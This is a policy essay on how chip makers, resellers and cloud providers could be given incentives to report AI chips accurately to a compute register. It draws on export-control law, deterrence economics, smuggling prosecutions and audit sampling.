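# Incentives for chip makers, resellers and cloud providers to report accurately on AI chips

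## What compute tracking asks of each firm, and why a firm might report falsely

Compute tracking means keeping records of where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them. These chips are specialised processors used in data centres to do the calculations behind large AI models, and a top one sells for $40,000 or more. A register is the database that lists the chips, their owners and every transfer between owners. It relies on information from the firms that make, resell and rent out the chips, and those firms may lose money by reporting honestly.

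Governments and researchers want such records for several purposes, each of which requires different records. Governments have the most experience with export control. The United States restricts sales of its most capable chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, decides who gets an export licence, meaning government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer. For this, officials need to know which country's companies end up with a chip. A regulator worried about the training of dangerous models would need to know who has thousands of chips working together, at home or abroad. Two governments that had agreed to limit AI development would need national totals that each could check, much as the International Atomic Energy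 Agency audits states' accounts of their fissile material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, because a chip can be in only one place while data and ideas can be copied. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of 250 billion web pages, and researchers publish many of the important algorithms in journals. Few firms can make chips, and Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied chip registration in 2024, estimated that the American designers Nvidia and AMD together held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. The case for tracking depends on dangerous models continuing to need a great many chips to train. An accurate register will not help much if somebody finds a way to train one with a few dozen.

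### One chip, from factory to scrap

OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) is a design for an international non-profit that would run a register. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) The design covers each point in a chip's life when someone has to report something.

The chip maker reports first. It gives each chip a unique identifier and sends that to the register with a description of the chip. Most makers already issue serial numbers, so this adds little work, but someone can scratch off a serial number or copy it onto something else. OHGOOD favors an identifier that is hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. It suggests putting a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, which the chip would use to sign data so that whoever holds it can prove so remotely. A separate security component would cost less than a dollar,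 but an owner could swap it out, so the key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Convergence Analysis judged this kind of hardware difficult to build and probably possible to bypass. In the meantime, OHGOOD suggests starting with ordinary serial numbers.

At this stage the chip maker holds nearly all the information. Designers such as Nvidia pay a foundry, or contract factory, to make their chips, so the foundry has its own count of what it produced. Foundries already have some duties to check their customers, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended in January 2025 through *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Someone must also decide which chips to track, and designers respond to where the limit is set. Nvidia, for example, developed the H800 and the H20 to stay within US export limits. OHGOOD does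 not settle whether to include borderline chips. Including them would leave fewer chips untracked, and removing a chip from a register is easier than finding one years later. Excluding them would require less of everyone involved, which may make it easier to win their support.

Then the maker sells the chip, often to a reseller, which here means any intermediary between the chip maker and the final user, such as a distributor, server builder or broker. OHGOOD suggests reporting each transfer to the register within about seven days. The buyer must at least confirm the transfer, since a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it still has. The buyer can use a chip's signature to prove that it has the chip, but the seller has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't. In practice both sides would sign off. However, a broker can't sensibly unpack and install every chip to extract a signature,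 so the middle of the supply chain would still rely on paperwork. The register would also make a know-your-customer (KYC) check on each party, probably once, when the party opens an account. This check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product, and it has to identify the real owners behind any shell company.

The chip maker isn't a party to sales after the first, so it knows only what others choose to tell it about them. High-end graphics cards also go to gamers and film studios, and OHGOOD would stop tracking a chip once it reached a low-risk owner, keeping only something like the retailer's order number. This is an obvious way for chips to escape tracking, so the design includes audits of retailers that release large quantities from the register. A large buyer who later accumulated such chips would have to register them again.

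Renting changes who controls a chip without moving it. A cloud provider is a firm that rents out computing power, and a neocloud is a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, so a register of owners alone would leave out much of the computing power that two leading AI developers use. Under OHGOOD, the provider would report a rental within seven days of its start, and later report the end date or any extension. Small rentals would need less detail. Only the provider and the tenant know about the rental, and the tenant may be subletting the capacity.

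Last, the owner reports that the chip is destroyed, broken beyond use, lost or stolen. Unlike a sale, a destruction involves no second party whose records could contradict the report. OHGOOD expects few large reports of this sort, since owners who upgrade normally sell their old chips, apart from a few very security-conscious ones such as intelligence agencies. A company that writes off several thousand chips at once would therefore need to explain why.

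So the knowledge starts with a few large, visible companies and ends up scattered among many small ones in many countries. Convergence Analysis thought a duty to register newly made chips was quite workable because it would involve only two or three American vendors. It saw worldwide reporting of transfers as harder, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The government would have to stretch the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and threaten to cut off non-compliant firms from American supply chains. The group expected allies to object, and it thought BIS lacked the money to enforce such a policy without help from Congress.

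### What each firm gains from a bad record

A chip maker has a financial reason not to question its buyers closely, because it may lose the order if it does. If it doesn't ask, it books the revenue on delivery and, unless the law says otherwise, bears none of the harm if the chips are then diverted, meaning moved to a place or user other than the one declared or authorised. Customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). These declared sales give an idea of how much money depends on who counts as an acceptable customer, though they don't measure diversion. The maker doesn't have to lie for diversion to happen, since its entry in the register would correctly name the company that bought the chips.

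The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre firm in Singapore, shows that an accurate record of a chip's first sale may not show where the chip ends up. Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) recounts that Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese company and became a customer and cloud partner of Nvidia. BIS began investigating it in late 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Two years later, the Malaysian trade ministry was still working with customs officers to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had been sent on, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. These inquiries don't prove that the firm did anything wrong, but a working register should make it possible to find out quickly where a batch of imported chips went.

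A reseller can profit from reporting falsely because some buyers in China will pay more than the ordinary price for chips they cannot lawfully have. The demand looks substantial. Voice of America cites a Reuters analysis of more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and building contracts, that found plans and sites worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia processors. That sum includes construction and power supply as well as chips. Legal sales reduce the premium but don't eliminate it. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China for a 25% fee to the US government, which smugglers avoid. A reseller in this trade has to enter false information, because an accurate record would name the forbidden buyer.

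A cloud provider wants to keep its tenants. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes largely to data centres serving Chinese customers from nearby countries. Instead of smuggling chips into China, a Chinese company could rent time on them abroad, apparently within the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Providers therefore had no reason to find out who ultimately owned their tenants. They now have a reason to keep their old records vague, because BIS has since taken the view that some of these rentals had breached a 2023 rule all along. Morrison Foerster's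 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

### Four ways for a record to go wrong

These motives produce different kinds of bad record, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A firm might falsely record a buyer in Singapore for chips that went to Shenzhen. Checking the record against an independent source can expose the lie. The buyer's confirmation may be enough, but if the buyer and seller are colluding, the evidence has to come from the chip itself, through an inspection or a cryptographically signed reply from the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on the location of exported chips.

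When a firm leaves a chip out of its reports, there is no entry for other records to contradict, so the remedy has to expose the omission. OHGOOD suggests a refundable deposit on each chip, so that an unclaimed deposit points to an unregistered chip. Figures that a firm reports for other reasons can also help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a building draws far more power than its registered chips could use, inspectors have a reason to visit.

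Most late reports are presumably innocent mistakes by busy staff. They still matter, because servers can cross two borders in the week before a firm files. The best response is probably a fixed deadline with a small automatic fine. A heavy penalty for lateness would encourage firms that miss the deadline not to file at all.

Deliberate ignorance is the hardest to deal with, because the firm's record matches what it knows and the firm has avoided learning more. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and warned companies against it in May 2025, in guidance that Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* summarises. The guidance lists red flags that a seller must resolve before going ahead with a transaction, including a sudden jump in orders, a residential address, and a data centre without the infrastructure to run what it is buying. Under US export rules, "knowledge" already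 includes awareness that something is highly probable. In November 2026, BIS made it riskier for sellers not to ask about a foreign data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about them, the law now presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller first resolves the matter, as National Law Review explains.

The order in which a government tackles these faults matters. Punishing only false statements gives firms a reason to leave entries out, and punishing only faults a firm knew about gives them a reason to learn less. Honest mistakes need separate treatment, and OHGOOD would grade its penalties, from a warning letter for a small firm that made an error to criminal charges for a large one that hid its chips on purpose.

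### The duties that exist so far

The closest the United States has come to a reporting duty aimed at AI training was a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed on 9 September 2024. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes it as a follow-up to a pilot survey earlier that year, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) gives the details. A US company would have reported every quarter if it was conducting, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same went for acquiring a cluster of machines with links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. BIS thought that at most 15 companies qualified. It would then have sent each company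 questions, with 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and 7 to clarify.

Under the rule BIS proposed, a company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so hiding a new cluster would have meant signing a false statement. The proposal was weaker on penalties, which were a fine of up to $10,000, less than the price of one top chip, or up to a year in prison. BIS had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The proposal carried out an instruction in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as repealed.

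The duties now in force come from export controls, and the newest use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by two and then by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do 989.5 trillion such steps a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 2 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

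On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). They also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered recipients that requires monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule gives foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an outside designer is not restricted. It also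 rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

Twelve million TPP is 758 H100s, by National Law Review's count, while the cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal is roughly 50,000 to 100,000, depending on the numerical precision used. The first figure is much lower because it limits how much computing power a Chinese company may rent without a licence, whereas the 2024 threshold was meant to identify the few firms able to train the largest models. A register for AI safety would have to start with US data centres, but the newer rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from them, whoever the tenant is, because the chips there have never been exported.

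## Fines, criminal charges and the chance of being caught

The standard economic account of penalties comes from Gary Becker, who set it out in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. Becker treated an offender as someone weighing a gain against a risk. On his account, a firm that cares only about money will keep to a rule when

p × F ≥ G

Here G is the extra profit from breaking the rule, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the firm pays it. This is lower than the chance that somebody notices the offence, because prosecutors also have to prove the case and collect the money.

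In an invented example, a reseller has declared a buyer in Malaysia for $100 million worth of chips, and diverting them to China would earn it an extra $30 million. The maximum fine is twice the value of the shipment, or $200 million. A 15% chance of that fine is enough to cancel the gain, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. If fines usually come to half the maximum, the chance has to be 30%. If diversion earns an extra $100 million, the chance has to be 50% even with the maximum fine.

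A delayed fine deters less, because the reseller gets its $30 million now and may not pay the fine for years. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, a $200 million fine paid after five years is equivalent to about $124 million today, and the chance of being caught needed to deter the firm rises from 15% to 24%.

Repeated offences raise the chance of being caught, because one discovery can expose the whole series. Suppose a firm diverts ten shipments, each with a 5% chance of discovery, and investigators who find one check the firm's records and find the rest. The chance that they find all ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A careful smuggler can prevent one discovery from exposing the others by setting up a new company for each shipment.

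### Companies that cannot pay

Under Becker's formula, a government can make up for a low chance of catching violators (p) by raising the fine (F), but only until the fine exceeds what the firm owns. Within that limit, raising the fine is cheaper than hiring more inspectors, because a higher fine costs almost nothing to write into law.

Suppose the reseller in the example is a shell company with $5 million in assets, whose owners take the $30 million out before anyone can collect a fine. The company can lose only $5 million, whatever a court orders. Even certain punishment would leave the owners $25 million ahead, so no chance of being caught is high enough to deter them. A company with $40 million in assets would need to face a 75% chance of punishment to be deterred. Economists and lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the fine or damages that would deter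 it. Raising the maximum fine from twice the shipment's value to ten times would not deter such a firm.

Smugglers can avoid fines by using a shell company that may no longer exist by the time investigators look for it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the usual method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

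If a company couldn't pay a large fine, a government can take the money before the chips ship, as with a deposit, or punish the people behind the company. American prosecutors rely on the second approach. A federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui over more than $300 million worth of servers that he allegedly bought through his company, Earthmade Computer, and sent to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. He faces up to 50 years in prison if convicted on all counts, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Few small companies could pay a fine of twice the servers' value, which would be over $600 million, so the threat of prison probably does more than a fine to deter others in his position.

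### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to punish violations. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the civil maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjusted for inflation, the $300,000 figure has been $374,474 since 15 January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustments because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the price index for October 2025, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

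The maximum fine is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed figure hardly matters for AI chips, because the second limit is higher for any transaction above $187,237, which is less than the price of five top chips. Above that, the maximum fine grows with the value of the shipment, so a big smuggler can't treat it as a flat fee.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A convicted offender can also forfeit the goods, any property used in the crime and, if the government can find the money, the gross proceeds. Taking gross proceeds is harsher than taking profits because the smuggler loses the whole sale price, including what it paid for the chips.

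The Act also makes it a violation to make a false statement to the Commerce Department about an export or to fail to keep required records. The law treats statements about exports as continuing, so whoever made one must correct it on learning that the facts have changed. For example, a reseller that truthfully names a Malaysian buyer must tell the department if it later learns that the buyer is sending the chips on to China. A register for AI safety would need much the same duty for chips that never leave the country.

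### What companies have paid

Two large settlements show how these maximum penalties work in practice. Both concerned technology for making or designing chips, rather than AI chips themselves. In both cases the customer was on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian supplier of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. It had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, through an alias. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary made at least 59 such exports between 2015 and 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, values the unlawful sales at $45.3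 million.

Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and $95 million in civil penalties. Each agency credited Cadence for part of what it paid the other, and *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues) gives the net total as $140.6 million. The Export Control Reform Act's $1 million cap did not limit the criminal fine, because general federal sentencing law allows a fine of twice the gain from an offence. The figures fit a gain of $45.3 million, which doubles to $90.6 million. A 20% discount for partial cooperation reduces that to $72.5 million, and forfeiture of the $45.3 million gain brings the total to $117.8 million.

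Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, settled with BIS in February 2026 for about $252 million. BIS (2026) called this the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. The company had shipped ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. It made 56 shipments to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, in 2021 and 2022, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The equipment was worth about $126 million, and the company paid the civil maximum of twice that value. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce.

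Cadence paid about 3.1 times the value of its unlawful sales, and Applied Materials paid twice the value of its own. Whether that is enough to deter depends on how much of the revenue was profit, which neither settlement discloses. If half of Applied Materials' $126 million was profit, a fine of $252 million would deter only if the chance of punishment was at least 25%. Another copy of a software tool costs almost nothing to make, so nearly all of Cadence's $45.3 million may have been profit. If so, the chance had to be about 32%, and higher still to offset the delay, since Cadence settled ten years after the first of these exports.

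The companies that received the two nine-figure fines have property in the United States, have shareholders and intend to stay in business, and they can pay. Their fines are not evidence that the same law deters a broker with a rented warehouse.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China.

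The scheme began around October 2023, according to the charges summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The servers passed through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports, and the conspirators allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes to send to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

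Because the buyer was allegedly part of the scheme, the threat of exposure came from a physical inspection. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. In December 2025, Sun allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China.

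Sun at first denied the charges, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Chang is a fugitive. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on $5 million bail. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. The accusations against Chang and Liaw remain unproven.

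Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company cut ties with all three men, and in August 2026 it announced that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes.

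Supermicro's shares still fell by more than a quarter after the charges, wiping out about $6 billion of market value, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, which cites Bloomberg. That loss is larger than $5 billion, which is twice the value of the servers. Investors presumably feared lost customers and lawsuits as well as fines. For a listed company, F in Becker's formula can therefore be much larger than the legal penalty, but a shell company in South-East Asia has no share price that could fall.

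### How likely is punishment?

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling ends in punishment, because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. More prosecutions might mean that investigators are getting better, or that there is more smuggling.

The available estimates suggest that chip smuggling could stay profitable despite an occasional large fine. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. If smugglers earned 30% on those chips, as in the invented example, they made $300 million, which is more than Applied Materials' $252 million penalty. If the trade continued at that rate all year, one fine of that size would take about a fifth of the profits. Smugglers might regard that as a cost of doing business, especially if somebody else had to pay the fine.

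BIS has little capacity to raise the odds of catching violators. In 2025, Transformer described the bureau's resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, which had to cover licensing as well as enforcement. Applied Materials has since paid more than that in a single settlement. BIS does get help from other agencies, including the FBI in the Cadence case and Homeland Security Investigations in the Applied Materials case.

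A short-staffed agency also has reason to prefer large American companies as targets, because they keep their emails, answer subpoenas and usually settle. Finding the owners of a vanished trading firm takes cooperation from foreign police and may recover no money. If BIS judged its work by the fines it collected, it would tend to pursue the firms that fines already deter fairly well.

For small intermediaries, more money for inspections and better ways to confirm where chips are would probably do more good than a higher maximum fine. The speed of inspections matters as much as their coverage. Prosecutors say more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers had left for China about seven months before the inspection of the dummy servers. An inspection that late can help convict someone, but it cannot keep the chips out of China.

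### Keeping a reason to stop

Penalties should give firms that have already broken one rule a reason not to do something worse. The economist George Stigler wrote about this principle, called marginal deterrence, in 1970. If theft and murder carry the same sentence, for example, a thief can gain by killing a witness.

The reseller from the earlier example has the same problem if it misses its deadline for reporting a $100 million sale. Suppose late reporting and diversion carry the same $200 million fine, with a 20% chance of punishment. The firm already faces an expected fine of $40 million for being late. Diverting the chips would earn it $30 million without increasing that fine, so it has a reason to divert them. If the fine for a late report were only a few thousand dollars, diversion would add almost $40 million in expected fines for a gain of $30 million, and the firm would have a reason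 to file its report and not divert the chips.

The remedy is to scale penalties to harm and intent, as OHGOOD would. American law already has smaller penalties for late paperwork. Exporters that file their trade data late can be fined $1,740 a day, up to $17,412 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026). This gives a firm a reason to file sooner, but only for about ten days, after which the fine reaches its limit. A register could use a daily fine that keeps rising, and sharply reduce it for firms that correct the record before anyone asks.

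Larger penalties depend more on officials' judgment. A record-keeping failure and a deliberate diversion involving the same $100 million sale have the same maximum civil penalty. The Act lets the Commerce Department set standards that consider how serious the violation was, how far the firm was to blame and whether the firm helped to disclose the violation. BIS issued new guidelines in 2024 that tie the penalty to the value of the transaction and the circumstances. Officials can therefore be lenient about honest mistakes, but a firm deciding whether to report a violation may not know how much leniency to expect.

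If the fine for late reporting is small, a smuggler who has filed nothing could claim when investigators arrive that the report was merely overdue, and offer to pay the $17,412 fine. The small fine should therefore be available only to a firm that can show where the chips are.

### The people who make the decision

Becker's formula treats a firm as one person, but the employee who makes a forbidden sale may collect a commission while the shareholders pay the fine. At Cadence, for example, the export control officer emailed staff on the day the Chinese university was added to the Entity List to say that sales to it would now need a licence. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters and its alias in English, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Employees of the subsidiary hid the real customer from the compliance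 staff, and some of those who worked on the sales earned commissions.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case similarly allege that the conspirators set out to deceive the company's auditors as well as the government. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over AI server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

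One reply is that companies decide how to pay their staff and how much power to give their compliance officers, so a fine on the company gives its directors a reason to change both. For instance, they could hold back commissions until a buyer has passed its checks. Applied Materials had to agree to audits of its export compliance and to yearly certifications to BIS, and the employees and senior executives responsible for the illegal shipments no longer work there. Still, a sales manager who expects to leave before any settlement may not care much about a fine on the company.

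Prison changes the calculation for that manager, because an employer can't serve the sentence in the manager's place. It also deters people with no money, provided that the police can arrest them, and Chang's case shows how easily someone abroad can avoid arrest. Prosecutors don't have to wait for chips to reach China, because attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. In another case from March 2026, they charged three people with trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company for shipment through Thailand (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

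Criminal penalties require proof that the person acted wilfully, which gives managers another reason to stay deliberately ignorant. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving intent.

Paperwork offences fit the formula less well than diversion does. A clerk who enters the wrong serial number has not weighed a gain against a risk, and a larger fine won't prevent the error unless it leads the firm to hire more clerks or buy better software. A firm with careless records gains mostly by saving money on clerks and software, so a small automatic fine, of the kind that suits late reports, should outweigh the gain.

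Export law can set a fine at twice the value of a transaction because an illegal export usually involves a sale. This would not work for a register meant for AI safety if a developer secretly kept 50,000 chips in its own data centre, because it would have sold nothing. At $40,000 each, the chips would be worth $2 billion, so the $10,000 fine in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal would be trivial. A better law would base the fine on the value of the unreported chips or on their computing power. The right amount would still be hard to set, because the developer would gain the freedom to train a model unobserved, which has no market price. Under a treaty, the chips might belong to a government that has hidden them deliberately, and a foreign regulator could not fine that government or jail its officials.

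## Cross-checks, inspections and location verification

A fine deters a firm only if someone can discover that its report is false. A regulator can compare the report with other people's reports, or it can check the chips themselves, in person or over the internet.

### Two reports of one sale

If the seller and the buyer must both report a transfer, neither can lie about it alone. Suppose a distributor claims to have sold 500 chips to a data centre in Malaysia but really sent them elsewhere. An honest data centre won't confirm the sale, because it would have to account for 500 chips it never received. If both sides list each chip's identifier, software can spot the mismatch at once. It can also spot a copied serial number, because the same number will appear in two owners' accounts.

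Tax authorities have matched reports in this way for decades. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns there. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people had understated income by well under 1% where someone else had also reported it, and by around 40% where they alone reported it. The next year, the authority sent some people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. The letters and the earlier audits made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the income that others also reported. So most Danes seem to pay because they can't get away with cheating, whatever they think of taxes.

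Dina Pomeranz studied trade between companies, which is closer to the chip business, in *No Taxation without Information* (2015). Chile has a value-added tax, under which a firm pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. A seller has a reason to understate a sale, but the buyer wants a receipt for the full amount so that it can claim the deduction. Consumers can't claim the deduction, so they don't have this reason to ask for a receipt. In an experiment covering more than 400,000 firms, the tax authority warned over 100,000 of them, chosen at random, that it was watching them closely. The warning mainly affected the sales to consumers that firms declared. It had much less effect on declared sales between firms, presumably because the receipts had already kept those figures fairly accurate. In a second experiment, the authority told a random half of about 5,600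 firms suspected of evasion that it was going to audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, but their customers did not.

For a chip register, this suggests spending the audit budget on whoever reports having the chips now. A data centre operator that expects an inspection will want its suppliers' entries to be right.

Comparing the seller's report with the buyer's adds little when both parties want the same false record, as they do when a smuggler sells to its own shell company and writes both reports. European tax authorities lose money to a similar scheme, called missing-trader fraud, in which a sham company issues real-looking invoices and disappears before paying the tax.

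Matching records can also lead firms to misreport something harder to check. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found this in Ecuador (*Dodging the Taxman*, 2017). When the tax authority told firms that other records showed higher revenue than they had declared, the firms raised their declared revenue. They also raised declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little more tax. A chip owner that can no longer hide a purchase might likewise falsely report the chips as scrapped.

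### Evidence the firms don't control

When buyer and seller collude, investigators need evidence from someone else. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) traced routes for restricted Nvidia chips using Chinese government, trade and company records. One route through Vietnam, India and Malaysia carried $13.4 million of chips between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. A customs office could search for these patterns automatically, although smugglers would soon learn to declare more plausible figures.

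Trade records probably reveal only a small part of AI chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $40,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth $18 billion.

In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses in China through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to anyone (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). The pages showed each chip's unique identifier. Lava cautioned that internet traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that it had not established any violation. With a register, an investigator could look up the 32 identifiers and ask the recorded owners to produce the chips.

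A trained model can also contain traces of the hardware that produced it. Training starts by filling the model with random numbers, and the chip divides this work among its processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so they leave different patterns in the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a research group called UnemploymentLabs found the Blackwell pattern in DeepSeek V4 and several other Chinese models. The method requires access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which outsiders have only if the developer publishes them. It also can't show where the chips were or whether the developer rented them lawfully. A safety regulator with legal access to unpublished weights might still use it to check which chips a developer says it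 used.

### Checking a random sample

An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and a share m of them is missing. If an inspector picks n chips at random from the register and asks to see each one, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − m)^n

If 2% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 150 has a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, chance of discovering that at least one is missing. For the same chance when a fraction m of the chips is missing, the inspector needs to check roughly 3 ÷ m chips, so detecting a 0.5% shortfall takes a sample of about 600.

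The size of the data centre hardly affects this calculation, but in a larger data centre a smaller percentage shortfall can be worth finding. The November 2026 remote-access rule starts to require a licence at the computing power of 758 H100s. If that many chips were missing from a data centre with 10,000, a sample of about 38 would probably reveal it. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to sample nearly 400.

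The inspector must spread the sample across the building, because servers commonly hold eight chips and thieves and smugglers take whole servers. Opening 19 servers covers 152 chips, but if 2% of the servers are missing, the chance of noticing is only 1 − 0.98^19, or 32%. The inspector should also pick some chips from the register and look for them in the racks, to find missing chips, and pick others from the racks and look them up in the register, to find unregistered ones.

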